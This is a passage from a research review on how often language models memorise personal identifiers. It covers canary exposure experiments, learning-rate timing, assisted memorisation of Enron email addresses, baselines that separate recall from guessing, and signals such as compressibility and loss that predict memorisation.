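Exposure was higher for the disguises that were harder for the model to decode. With one fruit per character, it could decode some codes that were not in the training data, but with chained fruits or binary digits it had little or no ability to do so. This fits the explanation based on the training signal, because an input that the model can't decode leaves it with a large error. The other three models also had exposures between the two extremes for every disguise, although the range for Qwen2.5-VL-32B was only 0.9 to 2.2.

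A model's weights can hold a secret even when exposure is low with the input removed. In a further task, two Qwen models learned to rewrite rough emails, and each canary's input contained its code in binary. After 64 appearances, both models produced all 64 training codes when given the matching binary strings, but none of 256 new codes. They had apparently memorised which string goes with which code, without learning to convert binary numbers. Without the binary strings, the models produced none of the codes. An attacker with the right string could therefore extract a secret that a test without it would miss.

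The effect of repeating a personal detail may depend on whether the detail is in the model's input. A model trained to rewrite customers' emails can copy a phone number from the customer's signature, but it has to memorise a number that it must supply when the input leaves it out. Noor and colleagues' canaries were missing from the input, which may help to explain why ten copies were often enough for leakage.

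The same reasoning may apply to pretraining. When an address occurs twice on one web page, the model can often copy the second occurrence from the first, so the second might add little to memorisation. If the two occurrences were on separate pages, the model would have to predict the address each time without an earlier copy to use. The exact-string count is two in both cases.

### When the secret appears

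In the next experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on hidden codes that each appeared eight times, all within the first, middle or last fifth of training. They used two learning-rate schedules: a constant rate, and cosine decay, in which the rate falls along a smooth curve.

The last column of the table estimates how large the cosine rate was in each period, assuming that it fell to zero. The cosine schedule started at twice the constant rate, so its value at time t, where t runs from 0 to 1, is:

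cosine rate = constant rate × (1 + cos πt)

| Period of the eight appearances | Median exposure, constant rate | Median exposure, cosine decay | Average cosine rate ÷ constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 | 1.94 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 | 1.00 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 | 0.06 |

With a constant learning rate, later codes had much higher exposure, presumably because the model had less time to forget them. With cosine decay, codes in the last fifth of training had almost no exposure. The average rate in that period was about one-seventeenth of the constant rate, so each appearance could change the weights only slightly. In the middle period, where the two rates were about equal, the exposures were also close.

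The timing of a code's appearances can affect memorisation more than doubling their number. In a related set of runs with a constant rate, codes with eight late appearances reached the maximum exposure of 13.29, while codes with sixteen early appearances had a median exposure of 9.29.

The two schedules in the table start at different rates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the decline's shape. The screenshot experiments are a better test because both schedules had the same peak learning rate. When each canary appeared twice, later placement raised exposure under a constant rate and lowered it under cosine decay, in all four models and every repetition. Early appearances were followed by a longer wait before measurement, so the researchers also measured each group 16 updates after its last appearances, and the pattern remained. However, the cosine schedule had a smaller total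 learning rate than the constant one.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a similar interaction in pretraining for data that developers save for the end of training. Small learning rates late in the run left this data underused, and a constant rate reversed the result. The paper measured loss, not memorisation.

Wei and colleagues also reduced the learning rate in Hubble, but found that text from the last quarter of training was memorised best, so a falling rate doesn't always favour early text. Hubble's models had far longer to forget early text, because their runs had tens of thousands of updates, compared with 313 here. Hubble's learning rate may also have stayed higher near the end. To judge whether late identifiers are at greater risk, a developer would need to know both the learning-rate schedule and the length of the run.

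### The gap between appearances

Schwarzschild and colleagues studied spacing with the same screenshot canaries, each appearing twice. They set the gap between the two appearances at 16, 63 or 125 updates and controlled when the second one occurred. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with cosine decay, canaries with a gap of 125 had higher median exposure than those with a gap of 16, regardless of when the second appearance occurred.

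The cause may be the learning rate rather than the gap itself. Suppose the second appearance is at update 297 of 313. With a gap of 16, the first is at update 281, when the learning rate has fallen to about 3% of its peak. With a gap of 125, the first is at update 172, when the rate is still above 40% of its peak, so that appearance produces a much stronger update.

Hubble doesn't isolate the effect of spacing either, because its larger corpus also reduced each identifier's share of the text.

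### Which other canaries are present

How strongly a model memorises a secret can also depend on how often other secrets appear in the training data. In GPT-OSS-20B, hidden codes ("canaries") had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times. When three-quarters of the canaries appeared 16, 32 or 64 times instead, those that still appeared four times reached the maximum exposure of 13.29.

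In this comparison, the number of canary examples also rises from 256 to 1,856, or from about 3% to 19% of the data. The model might have benefited from more highly repeated canaries, more canary examples of any kind, or fewer ordinary examples.

The screenshot version kept the original canaries, their codes and their positions fixed, and added other canaries that appeared 8 or 16 times. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's median exposure rose from 4.11 to 6.99 for codes with one appearance, and from 9.97 to 14.29 for those with two. However, the added canaries replaced 336 ordinary examples. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's exposure for codes with one appearance fell slightly, from 2.43 to 2.03.

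Exposure can rise without any extraction. None of the four models output a hidden code that had appeared only once or twice, with or without the extra canaries. Even after a code had appeared 16 times, Qwen2.5-VL-32B output it in only 73 of 216 tests, although it ranked the correct code first in 199.

A further test kept the data the same and changed only the order. Qwen3-4B was trained on two groups of 64 canaries, each of which appeared eight times. The group under study always finished near the 95% point of training. The other group finished either just before it, near 90%, or just after it, near 99%. Exposure was higher for 86% of the canaries under study when the other group finished first, with a median increase of 4.77.

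The researchers don't know whether the earlier group helped or the later group interfered. Earlier canaries may teach the model the format of a name followed by a code. To test this, the researchers replaced the earlier group with 512 different canaries that appeared once each. Median exposure was only 1.16, compared with 7.21 with the repeated group and 1.91 with no other canaries. Brief training on the format therefore doesn't seem to be enough, but the test used only one training run.

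Hubble tested whether one category of planted text affects the average results for another. Wei and colleagues trained three models with one category each (copyrighted passages, private information or test questions) and found that each matched the model trained with all three. They did not compare biographies trained with and without other biographies, so their finding does not necessarily conflict with the results here. Planted text also made up less than 0.1% of Hubble's corpus, compared with up to 19% of the examples here. Hubble's result makes it less likely that unrelated text affects an identifier much, but similar identifiers could still affect one another.

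Wei and colleagues and Noor and colleagues each trained a single model on records with many different counts. If highly repeated records help a model memorise similar rare ones, their dose-response curves could overstate the risk in a dataset where every identifier is rare.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used saved versions of the Pythia models to calculate whether an update on other training text would make a memorised passage more or less probable. For passages with more than five copies, these updates tended to make the passage less probable, so the model needed further copies to maintain the memory. For memorised passages with five copies or fewer, the updates had almost no effect on average. A rare passage may therefore stay memorised because training on other text does little to weaken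 the memory. The groups contained only 32 passages each, and none was chosen for containing personal data.

### Addresses that appear only once

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia passages, using each address exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. Because every address had the same count, the count could not predict which ones leaked, and its AUROC was 0.5 by design.

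Borkar and colleagues saved the model after every tenth of training and gave each version 25,000 short prompts from ordinary web pages. Some addresses did not appear in the output of the first version saved after the model trained on them, but appeared in the output of a later version. The researchers call this assisted memorisation. Late in training, it was more common than immediate memorisation, where an address appears in the output of that first version.

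To check whether more training of any kind would have made the addresses extractable, the researchers repeated the intervening training with different text, seven times for each of four addresses. The addresses became extractable in only 36% of these trials, so the particular text mattered.

Next, they looked at text that overlapped with the addresses. For john.mccarthy@gmail.com, this might include a different person's address that also begins with "john". They removed text containing the names in each address and retrained the model from the previous saved version. Of 177 addresses that had shown assisted memorisation, only 10 could still be extracted.

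This is good evidence that similar text helps, but the 94% drop probably overstates how much. In the earlier trials, changing the text without targeting the overlap prevented extraction 64% of the time. Those trials covered only four addresses and replaced all the text, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Removing the same amount of unrelated text would give a fairer baseline.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish addresses that showed assisted memorisation from others with the same first name. It found 87% of them, and 94% of those it selected were correct. The test data had three non-memorised addresses for each memorised one, so the 94% figure would be lower in a dataset where memorised addresses are rarer.

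The most useful feature was the number of two-token sequences that an address shared with text from the latest stretch of training. Its weight was 7.0, compared with 1.7 for the frequency of the address's domain, such as enron.com, and 1.2 for earlier occurrences of the surname. All three features count parts of an address. The results therefore show that counting only exact copies of an address can miss relevant repetition, since an address that occurs once may consist of pieces that occur hundreds of times.

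### Adding and removing other people's data

Borkar and colleagues then trained ten models on growing sets of addresses, from 10% of the collection to all of it. Each set included all the smaller ones. They generated text by sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The model trained on half the addresses leaked 57, and the model trained on all of them leaked 283.

Adding more addresses to the training data also made the addresses already there easier to extract. Those in the first 10% leaked more than seven times as often from the model trained with the full set as from the model trained with only that 10%. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model with more addresses leaked more of the existing ones. These comparisons reuse the same ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 45 independent tests. The increase was clearer with sampling than with greedy decoding.

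The researchers also deleted every address they had extracted, retrained from the original GPT-2 XL and used the same prompts again. The new model leaked addresses that the old one had not. They repeated the process, and after four rounds the prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

The researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data to rule out chance differences between training runs. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these controls.

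The newly exposed addresses had probably been close to leaking already, because they were more predictable to the original model than addresses that never leaked. When a company deletes one person's address at their request and retrains the model, another person's address can therefore start to leak even though it still appears only once in the training data. The company would have to test the new model to find out which other addresses had become extractable.

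### Synthetic secrets and real personal details

Schwarzschild and colleagues present their results as evidence about trends, not as estimates of how often real data would leak. They consider random codes reasonable substitutes for Social Security numbers or addresses, but warn that facts about a person may behave differently.

Unlike random codes, many real identifiers are partly predictable from the text around them. If an email signature contained the name Mira Tolvanen and the invented address mtolvanen82@example.org, a model could infer most of "mtolvanen" from the name but would have to memorise the "82" and perhaps the domain. Such an address falls somewhere between a visible code and a hidden one, but nobody has measured where.

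The canaries also share a fixed format, which makes them more alike than most personal details, and they sometimes make up a large part of the training data. They could therefore affect each other more than scattered phone numbers would. Borkar and colleagues' addresses are more realistic because they belonged to real people. But the researchers inserted them into unrelated Wikipedia passages, so the surrounding text lacked the clues that an email signature or contact page would provide.

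## Tests that separate recall from guessing

A model can output some personal identifiers correctly without having trained on them. Suppose Mira Tolvanen works for an organisation where every staff email address has the form firstname.lastname@example.org. A model that has learned the format from her colleagues' addresses can output mira.tolvanen@example.org even if that address occurs nowhere in its training data. A test that treats every correct output as memorisation would wrongly record this address as memorised at a training frequency of zero.

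Guesses like this can hide the effect of frequency. In an invented example, a model has memorised 1% of the addresses that occur once and 20% of those that occur 100 times. It can also guess 30% of the addresses in each group, whether or not it has memorised them. The share it gets right is:

correct = guessed + (1 − guessed) × memorised

| Count | Memorised | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30.7% |
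| 100 | 20% | 44% |

Memorisation rises twentyfold between the two groups, but the share of correct outputs rises by less than half. If the groups are the same size, guessing lowers the AUROC of the count from 0.75 to 0.57. Guessing can also exaggerate the effect of frequency if the most frequent addresses are also the most formulaic. Guessing was a serious problem in the hospital study, where the model produced about as many matches before fine-tuning as after.

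### Recall from context and recall from a name

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, distinguished two ways of getting an address out of a model, both of which depend on what the model retained. They call it "memorisation" when the model outputs the address after text that preceded it in training. They call it "association" when the model outputs the address after a prompt that an outsider could write, usually one containing the owner's name.

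"Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?" tested GPT-Neo models on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. It left out enron.com addresses because they follow an obvious pattern. Given the 200 tokens that preceded each address, the 2.7-billion-parameter model recovered 8.80% of them. Given only the prompt "the email address of [name] is", it recovered one address.

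Of the prompts that gave the model only a person's name, the best imitated the header of a forwarded email, including the line "Original Message", and recovered 40 addresses (1.24%). A shorter prompt that gave the same name but left out that line recovered none. If the model had linked names to addresses, the two prompts should have worked about equally well, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was mainly continuing familiar sequences. When they tried the longer prompt on addresses that were not in the training data, the model got 0.19% right, so guessing probably explains only a small part of the 1.24%.

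Guessing mattered much more when the prompt revealed the domain. With five example addresses from the same domain, the model got 37% right, while a simple rule that copied the most common format in the examples got 47%.

The same experiment shows how guessing weakens the link with frequency. The table gives the median number of times the correctly predicted addresses occurred.

| What the prompt contained | Correct addresses | Median count |
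|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens of original context | 285 | 30 |
| Name, in a forwarded-email header | 40 | 20.5 |
| Name and domain | 381 | 9 |
| Name, domain and five examples | 1,200 | 7 |
| All addresses in the test | 3,238 | 6 |

Addresses recovered from their original context were much more frequent than the average address, while those recovered from a name and domain were only slightly more frequent. The model and addresses were the same, so the choice of prompt alone could determine whether a researcher finds a strong or weak link with frequency. The median in the five-example row is low partly because that group contains over a third of all the addresses, so it has to include many rare ones.

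### Counting the name and the identifier together

When a prompt contains only a name, how often an identifier appears with that name may matter more than how often it appears overall. Suppose a company's switchboard number appears on 500 web pages, but next to Mira Tolvanen's name on only one. Her direct number appears on 20 pages, always next to her name. When someone asks for her number, a model may be more likely to give the direct one, even though the switchboard number appears more often.

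Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested this idea on models with up to 20 billion parameters. They gave each pair a score that combines how often and how closely its two parts appear together:

score = sum of (weight for each distance range × co-occurrences in that range)

Each time an address occurs near its owner's name, that occurrence gets a weight based on the distance between the start of the name and the start of the address. The weight is 1 for distances within 10 characters, 0.5 for 10 to 20 characters, and less for longer distances, down to 0.05 for 100 to 200. The score is the sum of these weights. For example, if the invented address mtolvanen82@example.org twice starts 15 characters after the start of its owner's name, the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

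For general facts, such as which country a town is in, accuracy followed this score much more closely than the total number of occurrences. For the Enron addresses, the two measures predicted accuracy about equally well. Shao and colleagues point out that the sample was small and that an Enron address nearly always appears with its owner's name, so the two counts are hard to separate. Their total also adds occurrences of the name to occurrences of the address, so it doesn't show how often the address itself appears. It is therefore plausible that counting pairs works better for personal data, but this has not been tested well.

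Even at a similar pair count, models recall some kinds of information much better than others. At a score of around 10, the 6-billion-parameter model got more than 30% of general facts right, but less than 5% of email addresses. The 20-billion-parameter model's best results were 3.3% for email addresses and 0.8% for phone numbers. In the Hubble experiments, random ID codes appeared with a person's name as often as every other detail did, yet the models couldn't produce them from the name alone.

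### Cues in the prompt

Even the true-prefix test can reward guessing, because the original text before an address often contains its owner's name. The researchers behind *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* measured how much of each identifier the prompt gave away. For a phone number, the cue score is:

cue = longest run of characters shared with the prompt ÷ length of the identifier

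The cue for an email address is the average of the scores for the parts before and after the @, weighted by length. Punctuation and endings such as ".org" don't count. If the prompt contains "Mira Tolvanen" and "example.org", the address mira.tolvanen@example.org has a cue of 1, the maximum. The address mtolvanen82@example.org shares 8 of the 11 characters before the @ with the prompt, and all 7 letters of "example", so its cue is 15 ÷ 18, or 0.83.

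The researchers tested three multilingual models on about 48,750 web passages in 32 languages. Each passage contained a name, an email address and a phone number. The table shows the true-prefix results for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Identifier | Correct | Average cue when correct | Average cue when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 527 (1.08%) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
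| Phone number | 118 (0.23%) | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Many of the correct phone numbers followed a prompt that already contained most of the digits, such as a fax number that differed only in the last one or two. When the researchers kept only email addresses with a cue below 0.5, the share correct fell almost to zero in every language. Prompts with a name but no original context produced 172 correct addresses, of which 143 were Gmail addresses, and most of those closely matched the owner's name.

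The best evidence of guessing comes from another 16,826 records whose email addresses did not occur in the training data. At each cue level, the model got nearly the same share of these addresses right as of those it had trained on, so training on an address made little difference on average.

Some of the largest model's correct outputs may still be memorised. They include a Belarusian email address with a cue of 0, and phone numbers in English and Swedish with cues of 0.20 and 0.33, so the prompts revealed little or nothing of them. Outputs with a high cue may also involve memorisation, because the model may have memorised the part that the prompt leaves out, such as the "82". Discarding every address with a high cue could therefore discard memorised ones too.

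The researchers repeated the test on the Enron emails with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. The average cue was 0.77 for correct addresses and 0.55 for the rest, a smaller gap than in the multilingual data.

The study doesn't settle whether frequency predicts memorisation, because the researchers did not group the identifiers by how often they appeared in the training text. If most appeared only once or twice, a strong effect of frequency would lead to a very low rate of memorisation.

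### Unseen text as a baseline

Another way to allow for guessing is to run the same test on similar text that the model wasn't trained on. Cooper and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated before the training data ended and 5,000 from later entries. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

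| Length of the ending | Trained text | Unseen baseline | Baseline as a share of trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

For 10-token endings, a researcher without a baseline would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorisation. The 24% shows that an exact match of this length is weak evidence of memorisation on its own, though it doesn't identify which endings the model guessed. For 50-token endings, the baseline comes from a single match, and the model had probably trained on that text in another source.

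Email addresses and phone numbers are usually closer to 10 tokens long than to 50, so a baseline is especially important for them. The 24% applies only to Wikipedia prose. The rate would probably be much lower for random phone numbers and higher for work email addresses that follow a known format.

Cooper and colleagues also turn the comparison into a test for individual strings. A researcher calculates the probability the model gives each unseen string, then sets a threshold that few of them exceed. With 999 unseen addresses and a false-positive rate of 1%, a trained address would have to be more probable than the tenth most probable unseen one. Anything that makes trained and unseen text equally easy to produce, such as copying from the prompt, also raises the threshold.

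The probability threshold for evidence of memorisation can be far below the probability needed for a string to appear in the output. By comparing *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author, the researchers found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the earlier book, but only 12.3% was likely to appear within 100,000 attempts. They reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that passes both tests.

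Some researchers argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, since models can complete text word for word when that exact text was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data may contain near-copies of the supposedly unseen text, which the model could have memorised. They add that researchers can measure how often models complete text that really is unseen, and require stronger evidence than that baseline. If a model assigns a string many times the probability it assigns comparable unseen text, the string is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

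The same correction can recover the effect of frequency. In the invented example at the start of this section, subtracting the 30% that the model could guess leaves 0.7% for addresses that occur once and 14% for those that occur 100 times, a twentyfold difference. This works only if the unseen addresses are as easy to guess as the trained ones in each group. If frequent addresses are more formulaic than rare ones, each group needs its own baseline.

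### Text that appears only once

The same problem affects claims that a model memorised something after a single appearance. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could reproduce. They found that 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples, and then inspected the rarer 6% by hand.

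| Type of rare sequence | Share |
|---|---|
| Templates whose variable parts are usually in the prompt | 54% |
| Variants of other text, such as different spacing or punctuation | 21% |
| Patterns such as numbered lists or repeated text | 17% |
| Combinations of common patterns | 8% |

Either the count of exact matches had missed other versions of the text, or an earlier version of the model could produce the sequence before training on it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, that when a model seems to have memorised text that appeared once, it has often reconstructed it.

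Huang, Yang and Potts also ran an experiment in which they inserted new passages once each into the training data of partly trained Pythia models and tested the models over the next 200 updates. With 128 examples per update, the larger model reproduced at most about 12 tokens in a row on average, and about five if the researchers had shuffled the passage's tokens. With larger batches, it reproduced shorter stretches of ordinary text, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. The researchers therefore think it extremely unlikely that models smaller than the larger one they tested can memorise an arbitrary long sequence from one appearance.

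Personal identifiers are much shorter, though. Twelve tokens could hold an email address, and even five could hold part of a phone number. The result is good evidence against memorising long passages after one appearance, but not against memorising a short identifier.

In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) divided the sequences that Pythia models could reproduce into those with at least six copies in the training data, those with a simple repeating or counting pattern, and the rest. The third group grew from 4.5% of reproduced sequences in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest, with 12 billion parameters. The share with simple patterns barely rose, so larger models seem to memorise more text that is rare and that they can't easily reconstruct.

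But the third group includes sequences with up to five copies, and the filter for patterns was narrow. Much of its ordinary prose was legal or religious text, which often exists in many slightly different versions. Prashanth and colleagues tested whether the sequences were common strings that the software had divided into different tokens, but this did not explain them. They suspect that the models memorised small differences between versions. Training on the other versions may have made those differences easier to learn, so these sequences aren't clear evidence of memorisation from one exposure.

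*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* compares the probability of an ending after its true prefix with its average probability after thousands of unrelated prefixes. An ending that is likely after many prefixes is probably common text. The paper applies this test to 1,000 sequences that each occurred exactly once in the Pile. Of the sequences the models could readily produce, about 40% were common text, and the other 60% or so may have been memorised.

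This check would mistake some guesses about personal data for memorisation. The address mira.tolvanen@example.org is improbable after an unrelated prefix but easy to guess after one that contains Mira Tolvanen's name and employer, so the metric could classify it as memorised. Experiments in which addresses leaked after occurring only once, such as those that inserted real Enron addresses into Wikipedia passages, also need a comparison with unseen addresses that are equally easy to guess.

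### Reports on released models

Developers sometimes publish memorisation tests of their own models, but without the counts needed to study frequency. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google ran the true-prefix test on a large sample of training passages, with 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation. It counted both exact matches and near matches, which could differ by up to 10%. It then searched the memorised outputs for personal information with a detection tool designed to flag too much rather than too little. The tool found no personal information in the memorised outputs of any Gemma 3 model.

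This is reassuring about long memorised passages but less so about short identifiers, because the test checks for personal information only in outputs that match the training text for nearly all of the 50 tokens. If the model gave the right phone number and then continued with different text, the output would not count as memorised, so the test would miss the number.

The strength of the result also depends on how many memorised outputs Google checked, a number it doesn't give. If none of 100 outputs contained personal information, the true share could still be as high as about 3%. With 10,000 outputs, the limit would be about 0.03%.

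The tests of other Gemma models have similar limits. *Gemma* (2024) reports that none of the first version's memorised outputs contained sensitive data, but Google had already removed some personal information from the training set. *VaultGemma* reports memorisation in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy, at rates that fell with each generation. It attributes the fall to changes in the models' design and training. A random sample can also miss repeated text, as apparently happened with the VaultGemma model.

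A low overall extraction rate could mean that the model memorises little personal data however often it appears in the training text, that the developer removed most of the personal data, or that the sample contained few identifiers that appear often. To tell these apart, a developer would need to publish how many identifiers were tested and extracted at each frequency, and how often the model produced similar identifiers that it had never trained on.

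## Attempts to predict memorisation from other signals

To find a better predictor of memorisation than the count, researchers have tried properties of the text, tests on smaller or partly trained models, training settings, and scores from the finished model. An auditor can get some of these signals before training, when deleting an identifier is still easy, but others only afterwards.

| Signal | When an auditor can have it | Outcome that researchers tested |
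|---|---|---|
| Redundancy, intrinsic dimension, compressibility | Before training | Reproducing a passage |
| The original model's response to the text | Before fine-tuning, but after one earlier run for calibration | Reproducing 50 tokens exactly |
| Output of a smaller or partly trained model | After a cheaper or partial run | Reproducing 32 tokens exactly |
| Learning rate, dataset size and other settings | Before training | Telling trained identifiers from unseen ones |
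| Loss, exposure and membership tests | After training | Extracting a planted email address or phone number |

AUROCs from different rows aren't comparable, because a signal that detects long memorised licence texts may not detect memorised phone numbers. Only the last row allows a direct comparison with the count on personal identifiers.

### Redundancy

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Frequency* that frequency is a surface measure and that redundancy, the part of a text that a reader could lose and still recover the meaning, is one of the deeper properties behind memorisation. They gave the Pythia models 32 tokens from each of about 10,000 passages and compared the next 32 tokens the models produced with the original text. They scored each passage by the share of its two-token sequences that appeared in the output, and counted passages scoring above 0.5 as memorised.

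The usual formula for redundancy is:

redundancy = 1 − H ÷ log₂(vocabulary size)

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the passage's tokens that are the token v, and H is the entropy, which is higher when the tokens are more varied. A 32-token prompt with no repeated token has an entropy of 5 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its redundancy is 1 − 5 ÷ 15.6, or 0.68. If the prompt instead contained 16 different tokens, each appearing twice, the entropy would be 4 bits and the redundancy 0.74.

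Zhang and colleagues report that about 79% of memorised passages had low redundancy, but it is unclear what "low" means. Their printed formula omits the minus sign in the entropy term H, and with or without it, the formula can't produce their reported averages of 4.15 to 4.45. Those values would fit entropy itself, which can't exceed 5 bits for a 32-token prompt. If the researchers used entropy, their "low-redundancy" passages were the most repetitive ones, and the result would agree with other evidence that models memorise simple text more easily.

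Their argument against frequency has a separate flaw. They split the passages into memorised and non-memorised groups before measuring the effect of frequency within each group. In the largest model, the average score of the memorised group rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as repetitions went from 0 to 60. But every passage in that group scored between 0.5 and 1, so the split had removed most of the variation that repetition could explain.

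| Copies | Passages scoring 0.1 | Passages scoring 0.9 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 9 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Many | 1 | 9 | 0.82 |

Repetition raises the overall average more than fourfold, but the average within each group is the same at both repetition counts, 0.9 for memorised passages and 0.1 for the others. Repetition mainly moves passages into the memorised group, which this analysis can't detect.

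The split may also explain an odd result in the non-memorised group, where the average score fell from 0.18 to zero at high repetition counts, because any passage that repetition had helped the model memorise would have been counted in the other group. The researchers' perturbation test has a similar problem. When they replaced 30 of the 32 prompt tokens, scores fell by 0.6 for memorised passages and by 0.01 for non-memorised ones, but the non-memorised scores were already near zero and could hardly fall further.

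### Intrinsic dimension and compressibility

Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of text passages. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it, even though it occupies three-dimensional space. Arnold used BERT, an older language model, to turn each token of a passage into a point in a space with many dimensions, then estimated how many dimensions the points filled by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. A standard website privacy notice had an intrinsic dimension of 2.08, and a description of towns and wildlife around a lake had 9.07.

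Arnold tested GPT-Neo models with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters on 150-token passages from the Pile. The effect of a passage's intrinsic dimension on memorisation depended on both how often the passage appeared in the training data and the size of the model.

| Copies in the training data | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Memorised complex passages less | Memorised complex passages less |
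| 10 to 99 | Memorised complex passages slightly more | Memorised complex passages less, but the effect was weaker |
| 100 to 999 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |

Intrinsic dimension therefore seems most informative for rare text, where the count is least informative because so many passages share the same low value. Some of the effect may come from the count, since passages with one copy and passages with nine fall in the same range. The sample was also small. Arnold divided 1,000 passages into ranges by count and averaged them within 25 bands of intrinsic dimension in each range, so each average covers about 13 passages if the ranges were equal in size. The paper gives no AUROC or R² for individual passages.

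Compressibility is simpler to calculate. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) measured it by dividing each passage's compressed length by its original length. Passages that compressed well needed fewer repetitions before Pythia-1B memorised them. But compressibility alone is a weak predictor. In Borkar and colleagues' November 2026 study of fine-tuning, its AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.78 across three models and six datasets.

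One formula may not suit every kind of text. Prashanth and colleagues predicted memorisation better by fitting separate models to highly duplicated, patterned and rare passages than by fitting one model to all of them.

None of these measures is designed for short identifiers. A phone number is too short for a useful estimate of its intrinsic dimension, and the estimate for the surrounding passage is the same whichever number it contains.

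### Testing the original model before fine-tuning

Borkar and colleagues had much better results with signals from the model that a developer is about to fine-tune. They calculated its loss on each passage and then ran a small trial. Starting from the original weights θ, they took one training step on a single passage x, measured how far the loss L fell, and discarded the change:

drop = L(θ; x) − L(θ − η∇L(θ; x); x)

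Here ∇L is the gradient and η is the step size, 0.00002. A passage that the model learns quickly from one step is a likely candidate for memorisation.

The researchers then trained a classifier to combine these signals, using one completed fine-tuning run in which they already knew which passages the model had memorised. They removed exact and near duplicates, as well as every passage the original model could already complete. The table gives the AUROCs for Pythia-1.4B on four of the six datasets.

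| Dataset | Compressibility | Loss | Gradient signals | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.615 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Enron emails | 0.657 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| Computer code | 0.633 | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| Chat logs | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 |

These values are high, but they don't show that the signals predict memorisation better than the count does. With duplicates removed, nearly every passage has the same count, so the count can't predict which ones are memorised. When the researchers kept the duplicates, counts and compressibility alone predicted memorisation very well on the chat logs.

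Repetition of parts of a passage also mattered. The researchers matched memorised passages with non-memorised ones that had a similar starting loss and a similar drop in loss, then counted how often eight-token pieces of each ending occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Among mathematical passages with a fast drop, the median count was about 4,700 for the memorised ones and 35 for the others. The Enron emails were an exception in Pythia, perhaps because so many emails share headers and disclaimers, but the memorised emails did have more overlap when the researchers used 32-token pieces.

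The ranking can reduce how many passages an auditor has to check, but the saving varies with the type of text. On a second sample of web pages, the top-ranked 1% of passages contained 94.6% of those that Pythia went on to memorise. On chat logs, the top 1% contained only 7.2%. Deleting the top-ranked 10% of code passages before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the memorisation rate from 3.72% to 1.87%, while deleting a random 10% reduced it only to 3.65%.

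The auditor needs results from an earlier fine-tuning run, but not necessarily on the same kind of data, since classifiers trained on one dataset usually worked on another, except on chat logs. A greater limitation for personal data is that the classifiers predict exact matches of 50 tokens. This measure can miss a correct phone number, as can Google's test of Gemma 3.

### Forecasts from smaller or partly trained models

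An older approach is to predict what a model will memorise by checking what a model trained with less compute has memorised. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to forecast which passages Pythia-12B would memorise. The forecast's precision is the share of passages memorised by the lower-compute model that the final model also memorised. Its recall is the share of the final model's memorised passages that the lower-compute model had also memorised.

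| Source of the forecast | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 70 million parameters | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished model, 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| Pythia-12B after 16% of training | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Pythia-12B after 72% of training | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-12B after 86% of training | 94.3% | 91.6% |

The last three rows cover only text from the first 16% of training. Their figures correct those in an earlier draft, where an analysis error made recall look substantially higher.

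If a small model reproduces a passage, the large one very probably will too, but the small model's failure to reproduce a passage is much weaker evidence that the large one will also fail. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model missed 44.6% of the passages that Pythia-12B memorised. Such misses matter most to someone checking for personal data, and Biderman and colleagues advise against using small models for this purpose.

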